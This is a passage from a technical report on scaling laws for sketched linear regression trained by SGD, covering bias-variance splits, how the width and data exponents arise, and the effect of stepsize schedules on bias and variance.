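This difference matters when comparing measurements with the theory, because a textbook bias that falls as a model widens may be almost entirely approximation error, as it is here.

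In linear models the estimation bias cannot be negative, because the average of several linear students is itself a linear student and so cannot have lower risk than the best one. Brown and Ali show that it can be negative for other kinds of model. A regression stump predicts one value below a threshold and another above it, and the average of two stumps can have three levels and fit better than any single stump. In Brown and Ali's experiments with regression trees, the textbook bias fell to zero while the approximation error did not, because the estimation bias was negative. Similarly, the average of several networks' predictions is generally not the output of a network of the same size. The split also holds for cross-entropy if the average model is the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

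Optimisation error is a different quantity. Brown and Ali follow Bottou and Bousquet, who define it as the risk of the trained model minus the risk of the model that best fits the same sample. Least squares on the fifty examples above would have an average excess risk of 1.3/48, or 0.027, so the SGD student's average optimisation error is about 0.010. This is close to its bias of 0.0125, but only by coincidence. With four examples, least squares would have an average excess risk of 0.65. An untrained student whose weights stay at zero has an excess risk of 0.45, all of it bias, so its average optimisation error is −0.2.

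### Counting the sketch as a source of variance

All of these figures are for a fixed sketch. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the student receives x1 − x2 or x1 + x2, and that the student then learns its best coefficient exactly. Its approximation error is 0 with x1 + x2, because it recovers the teacher's rule, and 0.8 with x1 − x2, so the average is 0.4.

If we also treat the coin toss as random, like the training sample, the student's average prediction over both outcomes is 0.8x1 + 0.2x2, which misses 0.2x1 + 0.8x2. The variance of this missed part, 0.2, is the textbook bias. The other half of the approximation error, also 0.2, is variance caused by the sketch, even though the student had unlimited data. Averaging the predictions of many students with different sketches would remove that half.

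When variance includes the randomness of the sketch as well as the training sample, it need not grow with width. A wide student depends less on which sketch is drawn, so that part of the variance tends to shrink as M rises, even if the part due to the training sample grows. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal and colleagues measured the total variance of deep networks over both training samples and random initialisations, and found that bias and variance can both decrease as the number of parameters grows. This is consistent with a theory in which variance with a fixed sketch increases with M, because the two variances are different quantities.

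When the sketch and the training sample are both random, the variance cannot always be attributed to one or the other. Suppose there are two sketches, A and B, and two training samples, 1 and 2. The prediction for some input is +1 for the pairs A1 and B2 and −1 for A2 and B1. Averaging over samples gives 0 for each sketch, and averaging over sketches gives 0 for each sample. The variance of 1 therefore comes entirely from the interaction between sketch and sample.

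Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that this happens in regression on random nonlinear features. If the fit has no regularisation, its test error becomes infinite where the number of features equals the number of training examples. The cause of this peak depends on the accounting:

- If only label noise counts as a source of variance, the bias itself becomes infinite.
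- If researchers first calculate the variance due to the sample and attribute the rest to the features, the features appear to cause the peak.
- If they calculate the variance due to the features first, the sample appears to cause it.

Adlam and Pennington instead give each source of randomness, and each combination of sources, its own term. They prove that only one such split treats all sources alike and stays consistent when some are averaged out. Under this split, the bias never rises with width. The peak comes entirely from the interaction between features and sampled inputs, and label noise makes it worse. Averaging over either many sets of features or many samples therefore removes the peak.

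Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, extended the fine-grained split to linear random features with a structured covariance, which is the sketched model fitted by ridge regression. They found a regime in which variance due to the features limits performance even when there are more features than examples. Their formula for the simplest case shows how the sketch can matter even for a very wide student. For D inputs of equal variance, a signal of 1, no label noise and an unregularised fit with N below both M and D, the error is

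(1 − N/D)/(1 − N/M)

With D = 1,000 and N = 100, the error is 0.947 at M = 2,000 and falls to 0.9 at infinite width. A student of width 2,000 can represent any linear rule on 1,000 inputs, so its approximation error is zero. The sketch still affects the error because many coefficient vectors fit the 100 examples perfectly, and the sketch determines which one the student learns.

Every split gives the same total risk, so measuring the loss cannot show which one is right. Treating the sketch as fixed suits the study of scaling laws because the approximation error is then exactly what remains with unlimited data, which the M term of the Chinchilla law describes. Treating the sketch as random would divide that term between bias and variance.

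### What the irreducible risk contains

The irreducible risk equals σ² only because the sketched model assumes that the average label for a given x is linear in x. Otherwise, min R also includes the error from any part of the average label that no linear function of the full features can represent. Suppose the labels in the example contain an additional term 0.5·(x1² − 1). This term is uncorrelated with both inputs, so the best linear weights are still (1, 1). Its variance is 0.25·2 = 0.5, which raises the irreducible risk from 0.5 to 1. A linear student cannot reduce this added risk with more width or data.

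Adlam and Pennington note that when the sample size, input dimension and width all grow in proportion, a linear teacher with noise can model a nonlinear one exactly. At finite size the match is imperfect because the nonlinear part varies with the inputs. The general upper bound of Lin and colleagues allows such targets, but its noise level must account for errors that are largest at large inputs. In the example, that noise level is 3 instead of 1, because the error from x1² − 1 is greatest when x1 is far from zero, and those inputs also move the coefficients most. Their lower bound requires the linear assumption.

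Label noise and the nonlinear part have the same effect on a linear student, but only label noise limits every model. A network that learns a feature like x1² can remove the error from the nonlinear part. If x1² is instead added to the full list of features, the missing term becomes one more direction with its own teacher weight, and its loss counts as approximation error for a narrow student. The boundary between irreducible and approximation error therefore depends on which features are on the list. For language models, the entropy of text corresponds to the label noise alone, so the constant in a fitted scaling law can exceed that entropy. Misjudging the constant also distorts the fitted exponents.

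Some papers leave the irreducible risk out of the loss. Adlam and Pennington, as well as Atanasov and colleagues, compare predictions with noiseless test labels, so the student in the original example would have an error of 0.8375 under their definition instead of 1.3375.

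## How fast does the approximation error fall as the model widens?

With unlimited data and perfect training, the bias and variance are zero, so the student's risk is the irreducible risk plus the approximation error. That error falls as M^(1−b), unless the target is so easy that the randomness of the sketch limits the rate.

### The projection formula

The best student's errors are uncorrelated with each of its M features. The features have covariance SHSᵀ with one another and SHw* with the label, so the best coefficients satisfy SHSᵀv* = SHw*, which gives

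v* = (SHSᵀ)⁻¹SHw*

The errors are then uncorrelated with the predictions too, so the label signal w*ᵀHw* is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of what they miss. Subtracting the predictions leaves

approximation error = w*ᵀ[H − HSᵀ(SHSᵀ)⁻¹SH]w*

For the earlier example with two inputs, this gives 1.25 − 0.75²/1.25 = 0.8, as before.

Bahri and colleagues derive the same expression for their student's loss with infinite data. They average it over an isotropic teacher, which turns it into a trace, and halve it because their loss is half the squared error. The expression is zero if the student's features span the same space as the teacher's.

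If we rescale each direction by its standard deviation, the target becomes a list u with entries u_i = √λ_i·w*_i, where u_i² averages i^(−b). The student's possible predictions then form an M-dimensional subspace, and its best prediction is the point of that subspace nearest to u. The approximation error in the formula is the squared distance from u to that point.

### The best that M features can do

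Averaged over teachers, the error is a sum over directions of q_i·i^(−b), where q_i is the share of direction i's signal that the student loses. Each q_i lies between 0 and 1. The shares the student keeps, 1 − q_i, always add up to M, because the subspace has M dimensions. The smallest possible error therefore comes from keeping the M strongest directions completely and losing all the others:

error ≥ sum of i^(−b) over all i > M ≈ M^(1−b)/(b − 1)

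Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, using almost nothing about the sketch except its number of rows. A student whose features are exactly the M strongest directions attains the bound.

The bound assumes that the features do not depend on the teacher weights, because a single feature equal to ⟨x, w*⟩ would leave no approximation error. A network that learns its features can move toward such a feature during training, so the bound does not apply to it.

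### Why a random sketch comes close

A random sketch mixes strong and weak directions, yet it does nearly as well. To see why, we can pick some k below M and choose v so that the student's weights on the k strongest directions equal the teacher's. This gives k equations in M unknowns, so many choices of v work. The shortest has an average squared length of W·M/(M − k − 1), where W is the sum of the squared teacher weights over those k directions.

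Every feature contains every direction, so this v also puts unwanted weights on the weaker directions. Each unwanted weight is a sum of M random terms, with a variance equal to the squared length of v divided by M. These weights are unrelated to the teacher's, so the student's average error is

(label signal beyond k) + (input variance beyond k)·W/(M − k − 1)

and the best student can only do better.

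If k = M/2 and the teacher is isotropic with weights of average squared size 1, then W is M/2 and the factor W/(M − k − 1) is about 1. The label signal beyond direction k equals the input variance beyond it, so the error is at most about twice that signal. For a = 2 this bound is 4/M, compared with 1/M for the best possible features. Both fall as M^(1−a).

For other values of b below a + 1, W grows as k^(1+a−b) while the input variance beyond k falls as k^(1−a). Multiplying the two and dividing by M/2 gives an error term of order M^(1−b), the same order as the signal beyond k. The approximation error is therefore of order M^(1−b), and the value of a affects only the constant.

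Lin and colleagues prove a stronger version of the upper bound. It applies to a fixed teacher and any spectrum, and it holds for all Gaussian sketches except an exponentially small fraction. For every k up to M/3,

error ≤ C·[(label signal beyond k) + E·W]

E = (sum of λ_i beyond k)/M + λ_(k+1) + √((sum of λ_i² beyond k)/M)

E bounds the variance that the weak directions can contribute to any unit-length combination of features. With a power-law spectrum and k = M/3, each of the three parts of E is of order M^(−a). For an isotropic teacher, the lower bound is a constant times the sum of the eigenvalues from the M-th onward, so the upper and lower bounds match. With the borderline eigenvalues 1/(i·log^a(i+1)), the same bounds give an error of order log^(1−a)(M). For a = 2, halving the error therefore requires squaring the student's width.

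### Numbers for a = 2

For wide students the lost shares have a simple formula. Bordelon and colleagues calculate how far, on average, the student's weight along direction i falls short of the teacher's. The shortfall, as a fraction of the teacher's weight, is

q_i = κ/(λ_i + κ)

where κ is the number that makes the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + κ) equal to M. Because the best prediction is a projection, the same fraction is the share of the signal that the student loses. This κ is the resolution threshold for a student limited only by its width: the student recovers directions with eigenvalues well above κ and loses those well below it.

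For λ_i = i^(−a), the threshold is about K·M^(−a), with

K = [(π/a)/sin(π/a)]^a

The same constant appears in the solution of Maloney and colleagues. For a = 2 it is 2.47, so a student of width 100 has κ = 0.00024. The student keeps 98% of the signal in direction 10, 50% in direction 64, 29% in direction 100 and 9% in direction 200. The best 100 features would keep all of the signal in the first 100 directions and none in the others.

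| M | b = 1.5, best features | b = 1.5, random sketch | b = 2, best features | b = 2, random sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.278 | 0.0100 | 0.0244 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |

For b = 1.5, the total label signal is 2.61, and the random-sketch student's approximation error is 11% of that at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000. A tenfold increase in width divides this error by about 3.2, and halving it takes four times the width. For the isotropic teacher (b = 2), doubling the width halves the error.

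The random sketch multiplies the error by 1.39 for b = 1.5 and by about 2.5 for b = 2. With an isotropic teacher, this factor falls as the spectrum flattens, to 1.9 at a = 1.5 and 1.5 at a = 1.2. Choosing features well therefore matters least for the flat spectra that researchers usually measure.

Bahri and colleagues tested the isotropic law on handwritten digits, using the random-network features whose spectra they had measured. With plentiful data, the loss fell as a power of the number of features, with an exponent close to the a − 1 they obtained from each spectrum.

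All these figures assume that training has finished. Bordelon and colleagues simulated a case with a = 1.25 and b = 1.5 and measured the gap between the student's loss and that of an infinitely wide student. Late in training the gap shrank as M^(−0.5), as the law predicts, but early in training it shrank as 1/M. Early on, only a few strong directions are active, and the student has far more features than it needs for them. The sketch distorts those directions by a relative amount of about 1/√M, which adds an error of order 1/M whatever the target. An exponent fitted to models that stopped training early can therefore be close to 1 regardless of b.

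### The ceiling on the width exponent

If the law M^(1−b) held for every b, the error would fall arbitrarily fast for an easy enough target. In the extreme case, the target lies entirely in the first direction, so the label is x1 plus noise. The best features then include x1 and leave no approximation error.

With a random sketch, every feature mixes x1 with all the other directions. To predict x1, the student needs a combination v of the features that gives x1 a total weight near 1, and such a v must have a length of about 1 or more. Any such v also picks up variance from the other directions. This variance is at least about the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance that those directions create among the features, which is of order M^(−a) because sketching preserves the power law. In effect, the M coefficients of v can cancel only about M of the unwanted directions.

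The hand-built student gives an upper bound of the same order. Here W is 1 and there is no signal beyond k, so for a = 2 this student's error is about 4/M². The formula with κ gives 2.47/M² for the best student.

Almost every target has some signal in the first direction, so this error is nearly always present. The approximation error therefore falls as M^(−min(a, b − 1)), except when b = a + 1, where it is of order M^(−a)·log M.

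For a = 2 and b = 4, a random-sketch student has an error of 0.0004 at width 100 and 0.000004 at width 1,000. Its error falls as M^(−2), where M is the width, while the error with the best features would fall as M^(−3). At width 1,000, the random sketch's error is about 12,000 times as large as the error with the best features.

The ceiling takes effect at b = a + 1, where the main theorem of Lin and colleagues stops. Beyond that point the target belongs to the kernel's own function space, and making it easier no longer helps the student. Their separate lemma on the approximation error gives M^(1−b) for every b above 1, which is too broad. Its proof takes the sum of the first k squared weights to be of order k^(1+a−b). For b above a + 1 this quantity would shrink as k grows, but a sum of squares cannot shrink as terms are added. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes b < a + 1.

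### Why other papers have a ceiling of 2a

In this report's notation, Bordelon and colleagues give the smaller of b − 1 and 2a as the exponent for both width and sample size. For a = 2 and b = 4, this predicts a width exponent of 3, but the error above falls with exponent 2.

The difference arises because their calculation for width sums i^(−b)·q_i², whereas the error of a single student is the sum of i^(−b)·q_i. Projecting a vector twice has the same effect as projecting it once, so the shortfall q_i enters a single student's error only to the first power. The sum with q_i² is the error of the average prediction of many students with different sketches.

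For example, when the target is x1, a = 2 and M = 100, the student predicts about 0.99976·x1 plus a mixture of other directions with a variance of 0.00024. The missing part of x1 adds only 0.00000006 to the risk. The mixture differs from one sketch to the next, so averaging many students removes it and leaves only the error from the missing part of x1, which is of order M^(−2a). Bordelon and colleagues include the mixture in their analysis of ensembles, as a variance due to the sketch that persists with unlimited data, but they leave it out when deriving their exponents.

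Their simulations could not have shown the discrepancy, because they used a = 1.25 and b = 1.5, so the exponent b − 1 was 0.5, far below either ceiling. They also describe targets easy enough to reach their ceiling, those with b above 2a + 1, as rare in natural data. The ceiling for a single student starts at b = a + 1, so it affects a wider range of targets.

For sample size, the ceiling on the exponent is 2a. Bahri and colleagues use a formula for an infinitely wide student fitted exactly to N noiseless examples. The threshold enters that formula squared, so a target in the first direction leaves an error of order N^(−2a). The exact formulas of Defilippis and colleagues and of Atanasov and colleagues for sketched ridge regression lead to the same ceilings, a for width and 2a for sample size. In terms of the source exponent r = (b − 1)/(2a), making the target smoother stops improving the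 rate in width once r reaches 1/2 and the rate in sample size once r reaches 1.

An isotropic teacher, with b = a, stays below both ceilings, so Bahri and colleagues find the same exponent, a − 1, for width and for data. They can also turn one loss formula into the other by exchanging features and training examples. This symmetry fails for targets with b above a + 1.

### When the data have finitely many directions

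The inputs so far have had infinitely many directions, so a student of any finite width missed some of the signal. Maloney and colleagues instead draw their data from a latent space with a finite number L of underlying directions, whose variances follow the power law. A student with L or more features has L independent mixtures of the L latent coordinates, so it can recover them all and represent any linear rule. Its approximation error is then exactly zero.

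Below that point, their solution for an isotropic teacher with weights of variance 1 gives an error, in the present notation, of

L^(1−a)·{K·[(L/M)^(a−1) − 1] + [2 + (a − 1)(1 − K)]·(1 − M/L)}

When M is much smaller than L, the approximation error is close to K·M^(1−a), the law for infinitely many directions. With a = 2 and L = 1,000, the error is 8% below that law at M = 100, 45% below at M = 500 and 88% below at M = 900. It reaches zero at M = 1,000.

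Maloney and colleagues simulated this breakdown with a = 2 and 1,000 latent directions. They increased the sample size while keeping more features than latent directions, and the test loss dropped abruptly to zero as the sample size reached 1,000. Without label noise, their formula for the loss is symmetric in width and sample size, so the loss of a student with unlimited data drops the same way when its width M reaches 1,000. With label noise, its risk levels off at σ² instead, so the breakdown looks like a plateau on a plot of total test loss.

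Well below L, the change is harder to notice. For students with the best ridge penalty, Maloney and colleagues found that their simulations followed

c·[(1/M + 1/N)^(a−1) − L^(1−a)]

The size of the latent space, L, affects the loss only through a subtracted constant. Fitting the usual three-term law to models much smaller than L would give the right exponent, but the fitted R* would be lower than σ² by c·L^(1−a). The formula without the subtracted constant fitted the simulations poorly once M approached L. In 2022, Maloney and colleagues wrote that language models had not yet shown this departure from the uncorrected formula, and proposed fitting the corrected one to larger models to estimate L for natural language.

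The upper bound of Lin and colleagues requires at least 2M directions with nonzero variance, but any simulation has to stop at a finite number. They used 20,000 directions for a = 1.5 and 2,000 for a = 2, with isotropic teachers, and fitted width exponents of 0.54 and 1.07, where the theory gives 0.5 and 1. Both fits are slightly too steep, and truncation would bias them in that direction.

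## How fast does the bias fall with data when each example is used once?

A student's width limits which directions it can represent, and the amount of data limits how many of those it has time to learn. Under one-pass SGD, the data limit follows from the average effect of a single update.

### One direction at a time

An infinitely wide student sees every direction and has no approximation error, so it is the simplest case. Let δ = w − w* be the error in its weights. The label is ⟨x, w*⟩ plus noise, so one SGD step on a new example gives

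new δ = δ − γ·⟨x, δ⟩·x + γ·noise·x

The current δ depends only on earlier examples, so it is independent of x, and we can average over x while holding δ fixed. The noise term averages to zero and ⟨x, δ⟩·x averages to Hδ. Along direction i, H multiplies by λ_i, so

average new δ_i = (1 − γλ_i)·δ_i

This step relies on using each example only once. If the student had seen the example before, δ would already contain some of that example's noise, and the average would not separate as cleanly.

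Training starts from w = 0, so the error along direction i starts at −w*_i. After N examples, a fraction (1 − γλ_i)^N of it remains on average, which is about exp(−γλ_i·N). This fraction falls to 37% when N = 1/(γλ_i), which is i^a/γ for λ_i = i^(−a). With a = 2 and γ = 1, that takes 100 examples for direction 10 and 10,000 for direction 100.

The bias adds up the squared average errors, each weighted by its eigenvalue:

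bias = sum over i of i^(−b)·(1 − γλ_i)^(2N)

After 10,000 examples, the student in this example still misses 0.03% of the signal in direction 50, 14% in direction 100, 61% in direction 200 and 98% in direction 1,000.

In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) found the same ordering for a student trained on a fixed sample by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Again, the time to learn a direction varies inversely with its eigenvalue, and their simulated learning curves followed the theory. But with a fixed sample, learning each direction also depends on all the other eigenvalues, and this coupling slows training.

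### From learning times to a power law

By the time the student has seen N examples, it has learned the directions with λ_i above about 1/(γN). For λ_i = i^(−a), these are the first

k = (γN)^(1/a)

directions. The label signal beyond direction k is of order k^(1−b), so the bias is of order

(γN)^(−(b−1)/a)

For a = 2, b = 1.5, N = 10,000 and γ = 1, with all constants set to 1, the student learns 100 directions and has an estimated bias of 0.1. The full sum gives 0.15, so the constant factor is about 1.5. Reducing the bias tenfold requires 10,000 times as much data, which raises the number of learned directions to 10,000.

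If b stays at 1.5 but a rises to 3, the student learns only about 22 directions from the same 10,000 examples, and the bias is 0.22. With a = 1.2, it learns about 2,150 directions and the bias is 0.02. A steeper spectrum therefore makes the same target slower to learn.

The stepsize γ = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but is too large for an actual run. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) gives a recurrence for the expected squared error along each direction. For Gaussian inputs with a = 2 and one example per step, it implies that the error grows without limit if a constant γ exceeds about 0.61. Reducing γ has the same effect on the bias as reducing the number of examples by the same factor. With γ = 0.1, the 10,000 examples count as 1,000, so the student learns 32 directions and the bias is 0.18.

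For an infinitely wide student, the law holds for every b above 1. The error left in the learned directions is exponentially small, so it never limits the rate. The data exponent therefore has no ceiling like the 2a ceiling in ridge regression.

### Why data buy less than width

The approximation error falls as M^(−(b−1)) and the bias as N^(−(b−1)/a). Both exponents come from the same tail of the label signal. They differ by a factor of a because each additional direction takes one more coefficient in the student but an increasing number of extra examples. Direction i requires i^a/γ examples in total. With a = 2 and γ = 1, going from 100 directions to 101 takes 201 more examples, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 takes 2,001.

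For a = 2 and b = 1.5, halving either error requires four times as many directions, which takes four times the width for the approximation error and sixteen times the data for the bias. The data exponent is 1/a times the width exponent for any b, so the two exponents are close when the spectrum is flat (a near 1). At a = 1.2, the data exponent is 83% of the width exponent.

Bahri and colleagues derived equal exponents for width and data, but for student models fitted exactly to their sample. A single pass stops well short of an exact fit, so their result does not contradict this one.

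### The bounds for a finite student

A student of width M learns along the eigenvectors of the sketched covariance SHSᵀ, whose eigenvalues also follow j^(−a), but only up to j = M. For isotropic teachers, and then for all targets with 1 < b < a + 1, Lin and colleagues prove the following bounds, which hold up to constant factors for all but an exponentially small fraction of sketches:

- bias ≤ C·max{M^(1−b), (γN_eff)^(−(b−1)/a)}
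- bias ≥ c·(γN_eff)^(−(b−1)/a), provided that (γN_eff)^(1/a) ≤ M/3

Here N_eff is N/log₂N, as before, and γ must be below a constant that depends on a. For an isotropic teacher, b = a and the data exponent is 1 − 1/a.

The upper bound comes from treating strong and weak directions differently. A direction with eigenvalue λ and teacher weight w adds λ(1 − γλ)^(2N)·w² to the bias, and the factor in front of w² is never more than about 1/(5γN), whatever λ is. The k strongest directions together therefore add at most a constant times W/(γN_eff), where W is the sum of their squared teacher weights. For the remaining directions, Lin and colleagues count the entire signal as lost:

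bias ≤ C·[W/(γN_eff) + label signal beyond k], for any k up to M/3

Both terms are of order k^(1−b) when k = (γN_eff)^(1/a). But k can be at most M/3, so if (γN_eff)^(1/a) is larger than that, we take k = M/3, and the second term is of order M^(1−b).

The M^(1−b) in the upper bound therefore comes from the method of proof, and a student with plenty of data has much less bias than that. The student's weakest direction has an eigenvalue of order M^(−a), so once γN is well above M^a, the error shrinks exponentially along every direction. For M = 100 and a = 2, with constants set to 1 and a constant stepsize of 1, about 14% of the signal in the weakest direction is still missing after 10,000 examples, and about two billionths after 100,000.

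The loose bound does no harm to the scaling law, because the approximation error is of order M^(1−b) anyway. The lower bound's condition is harmless for the same reason, since the data term is at most of order M^(1−b) wherever the condition fails. Approximation error and bias together are therefore of order

M^(1−b) + (γN_eff)^(−(b−1)/a)

for every M and N.

The upper bound is looser for targets with b above a + 1. W is then at least the squared teacher weight of the first direction, so the bound falls no faster than 1/(γN_eff), but the infinitely wide student's bias falls faster.

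The logarithm in N_eff appears because the stepsize is halved repeatedly, so the stepsizes add up to at most 2γN_eff over all N steps. With N = 10,000 and γ = 1, they add up to about 1,500, compared with 10,000 for a constant stepsize. In the example with a = 2 and b = 1.5, this smaller total raises the full sum for the bias from 0.15 to 0.24.

A logarithm like this also distorts measured exponents. On log-log axes, the slope of N/log N is 1 − 1/ln N, which is 0.89 at N = 10,000 and 0.95 at a billion. A true exponent of 0.25 would therefore look like 0.22 with around 10,000 examples. Lin and colleagues show that the logarithm disappears if SGD keeps a constant stepsize and returns the average of all its iterates instead of the last one.

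### What happens without a power law

The learning argument also works for the borderline spectrum λ_i = 1/(i·log^a(i+1)) with an isotropic teacher. After N examples, the student has learned about γN/log^a(γN) directions, more than with any power law of exponent above 1. But the signal beyond direction k is now of order log^(1−a)(k), so Lin and colleagues obtain

R(M,N) = σ² + Θ(log^(1−a)(M)) + Θ(log^(1−a)(γN_eff))

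where Θ means "of the order of, from above and below".

For a = 2, γ = 1 and natural logarithms, the student learns about 300 directions from 10,000 examples and misses about 0.175 of the signal. With 100 million examples, it learns about 570,000 directions and misses about 0.075. The error therefore falls by a factor of 2.3 when the data grows by a factor of 10,000, whereas it would fall by a factor of 100 with λ_i = i^(−2) and an isotropic teacher.

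On logarithmic axes, this error curve falls with a slope of about 0.13 at N = 10,000 and 0.07 at N = 100 million. Over a short range of N, a researcher could mistake it for a power law with a small exponent, but that fit would underestimate the error at larger N.

If λ_i = exp(−i) and the teacher is isotropic, the bias sum is close to 1/(2γN), which is a power law in N, but the approximation error shrinks exponentially in M. The data exponent depends only on how much label signal lies in directions with eigenvalues below 1/(γN), which here is proportional to 1/(γN).

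These cases show that the Chinchilla form requires two power laws in the signal. The signal beyond direction M must fall as a power of M for the loss to fall as a power of M, and the signal in directions with eigenvalues below λ must fall as a power of λ for the loss to fall as a power of N. If both hold, the eigenvalues must also follow a power of their rank, at least approximately.

### Schedules and the sum of the stepsizes

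If the stepsize changes during training, the error along direction i is multiplied by the product of the factors (1 − γ_t·λ_i), where γ_t is the stepsize at step t. For the weak directions that determine the bias, this product is close to exp(−λ_i·(sum of γ_t)). The sum of the stepsizes therefore replaces γN in the bias law, regardless of their order. The name "intrinsic time" for this sum comes from *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), which covers the whole loss curve under arbitrary schedules.

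The table compares schedules that start from or rise to the same γ, for a = 2, b = 1.5 and N = 10,000.

| Schedule | Sum of stepsizes | Bias relative to constant stepsize |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | γN | 1 |
| Warmup for 5% of steps, constant for 65%, exponential decay for 30% | 0.71γN | 1.09 |
| Linear or cosine decay to zero | 0.5γN | 1.19 |
| Cubic decay, γ(1 − t/N)³ | 0.25γN | 1.41 |
| Halving every N/log₂N steps | 0.15γN | 1.61 |

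Only the last schedule falls further behind as N grows. At a billion examples its ratio is 1.97, while linear decay stays at 1.19.

The second row is an example of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which some developers use to train language models. Chen and colleagues analyse such schedules for the sketched student, with an exponential decay at the end and with the stable and decay phases each taking a fixed share of the steps. For b < a + 1 and one example per step, they prove that approximation error and bias together are of order

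M^(1−b) + (γN)^(−(b−1)/a)

so the bias benefits from the full horizon γN and the logarithm disappears. The variance depends on a shorter horizon of γN/log N, because the later steps shrink the noise from earlier ones.

A constant stepsize gives the smallest bias in the table, but it leaves noise of order γ in the last iterate, however long the run. Bordelon and Mori calculate that the best constant stepsize therefore shrinks as N^(−(b−1)/(a+b−1)), and the excess risk falls at the same rate. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.25. Lowering the stepsize only toward the end keeps the steps large for most of the run, which reduces the bias, and still leaves time to remove the noise.

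The stepsize need not decay exponentially. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning-Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, study the last iterate of one-pass SGD in kernel regression with stepsizes γ(1 − t/N)^p. For targets with b < a, they prove that the excess risk is at most of order N^(−(b−1)/a), without a logarithm, if γ is a suitable constant and p exceeds (b − 1)/(a + 1 − b). In the running example this threshold is 1/3, so linear decay (p = 1) is enough. They attribute the logarithm in the rates of Lin and colleagues to exponential decay making the stepsize too small too early.

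They also prove that one pass cannot do better on such targets. If every stepsize stays below a constant, as stability requires, there are data distributions for which the excess risk is at least of order N^(−(b−1)/a). The bias limits the rate because the sum of the stepsizes, and therefore the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue among the directions the student has learned, can grow no faster than N.

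The best possible method could achieve a worst-case rate of N^(−(b−1)/b). With a = 2, b = 1.5 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.046, compared with 0.1 for one pass. The sample therefore contains information about weak directions that one pass is too short to extract, and reusing the examples can recover some of it.

### The best schedule

Bordelon and Mori looked for the schedule that gives the lowest final risk for a known number of steps. Their student receives the M strongest directions instead of a random sketch, which simplifies the dynamics and leaves the bias law unchanged. The best schedule depends on whether b is above or below a, a division that Li and colleagues found independently.

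When b < a, the bias limits how fast the risk falls. The best schedule keeps the stepsize at its largest stable value for most of the run, then lowers it roughly in proportion to the remaining time raised to the power 2a − 1. The share of the run spent on this decay shrinks as N^(−(a−b)/(2a−1)), where N is the number of steps. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, with the constant set to 1, the decay lasts for 22% of a run of 10,000 steps and 3% of a run of a billion steps.

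For b > a, the weak directions carry so little signal that learning them with a larger stepsize adds more error from noise than it removes in bias. The best schedule then starts at a stepsize γ of about N^(a/b−1) and decays from the first step, with the same power 2a − 1. With this smaller γ in the bias law, γN is of order N^(a/b) and the bias falls as N^(−(b−1)/b), which matches the rate of the best possible method. For a = 2, b = 2.5 and 10,000 examples, the starting stepsize is about 0.16 and the student learns about 40 directions instead of 100.

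Bordelon and Mori checked these results by optimising the stepsizes numerically on the exact recurrence. For a = 5 and b = 3.5, the final risk fell with an exponent of about 0.5, compared with 1/3 for the best constant stepsize. For a = 2 and b = 3.5, the exponents were about 0.71 with optimised stepsizes and about 0.56 with the best constant stepsize. All four exponents agree with the theory.

They then looked for signs of the two regimes in real networks. The theory predicts that, when the schedule decays to zero, the best starting stepsize does not depend on training length if b < a and shrinks as training lengthens if b > a. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-5M images with SGD and polynomial decay, the best starting stepsize stayed about constant. In transformers with 125 million parameters trained on web text, it shrank with longer training, even with cosine decay.

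The image result fits the linear model better than the text result does. The transformers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, but the theory covers only plain SGD. A best stepsize that shrinks with longer training is consistent with b > a for text, but Adam's rescaling could also cause it, and Bordelon and Mori did not measure a or b for their transformers.

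## Why does the variance not make wider models worse?

Approximation error and bias both shrink as a student gets wider or trains on more data. Under one-pass SGD, the variance stops growing beyond a certain width, whereas in classical theory it keeps growing. This is because training has time to learn only a limited number of directions, and the directions it has barely learned add very little noise.

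### How much noise one direction keeps

Consider a direction of the sketched covariance with eigenvalue μ. Each SGD step adds γ·noise·x to the student's coefficient along it, where x is the input's component in that direction and has variance μ. Each step therefore adds about γ²σ²μ to the variance of the coefficient. It also multiplies the noise from earlier steps by (1 − γμ), so old noise fades at the same rate as the initial error. At a constant stepsize, the two effects balance when the variance of the coefficient is about γσ²/2. The risk weights this by μ, so the direction adds γμσ²/2 to the risk however long training lasts. (For a narrow student, σ² here includes the part of the signal it cannot represent, which acts as extra noise.)

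To get below this level, the stepsize has to fall. In the schedule of Lin and colleagues, it halves every N_eff = N/log₂N steps. At stepsize γ_t, a direction forgets its old noise in about 1/(γ_t·μ) steps, so each halving also halves the noise until γ_t drops to about 1/(μN_eff). Later steps are too small to change the coefficient much. The noise left at that point adds

μ·σ²/(2μN_eff) = σ²/(2N_eff)

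to the risk. The eigenvalue cancels, so a strong direction and a weak one cost the same once training has learned them. The cost is roughly that of estimating one number from N_eff noisy measurements.

If μ is below 1/(γN_eff), the direction never reaches a balance. Its noise accumulates, mostly during the first stage, to about N_eff·γ²σ²μ, and this adds

μ·N_eff·γ²σ²μ = (γN_eff·μ)²·σ²/N_eff

These two results explain the effective number of directions D in the bounds above, which counts a learned direction as 1 and any other as (γN_eff·μ)². Lin and colleagues take the formula from *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which proves that the variance is σ²·D/N_eff up to a constant factor. This expression does not include the number of input dimensions. Wu, Zou and colleagues also found that, for the same sum of stepsizes, polynomial decay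 never gives a lower variance than decay by halving, beyond a constant factor.

Chen and colleagues calculated how quickly the effect of noise fades during training. Noise from step t enters the final risk with a weight of about γ_t²·(1 + R_t)^(1/a − 2), where R_t is the sum of all later stepsizes. For a = 2, noise from a step with R_t = 99 contributes about a thousandth as much as noise from an equally large final step.

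### Where the growth stops

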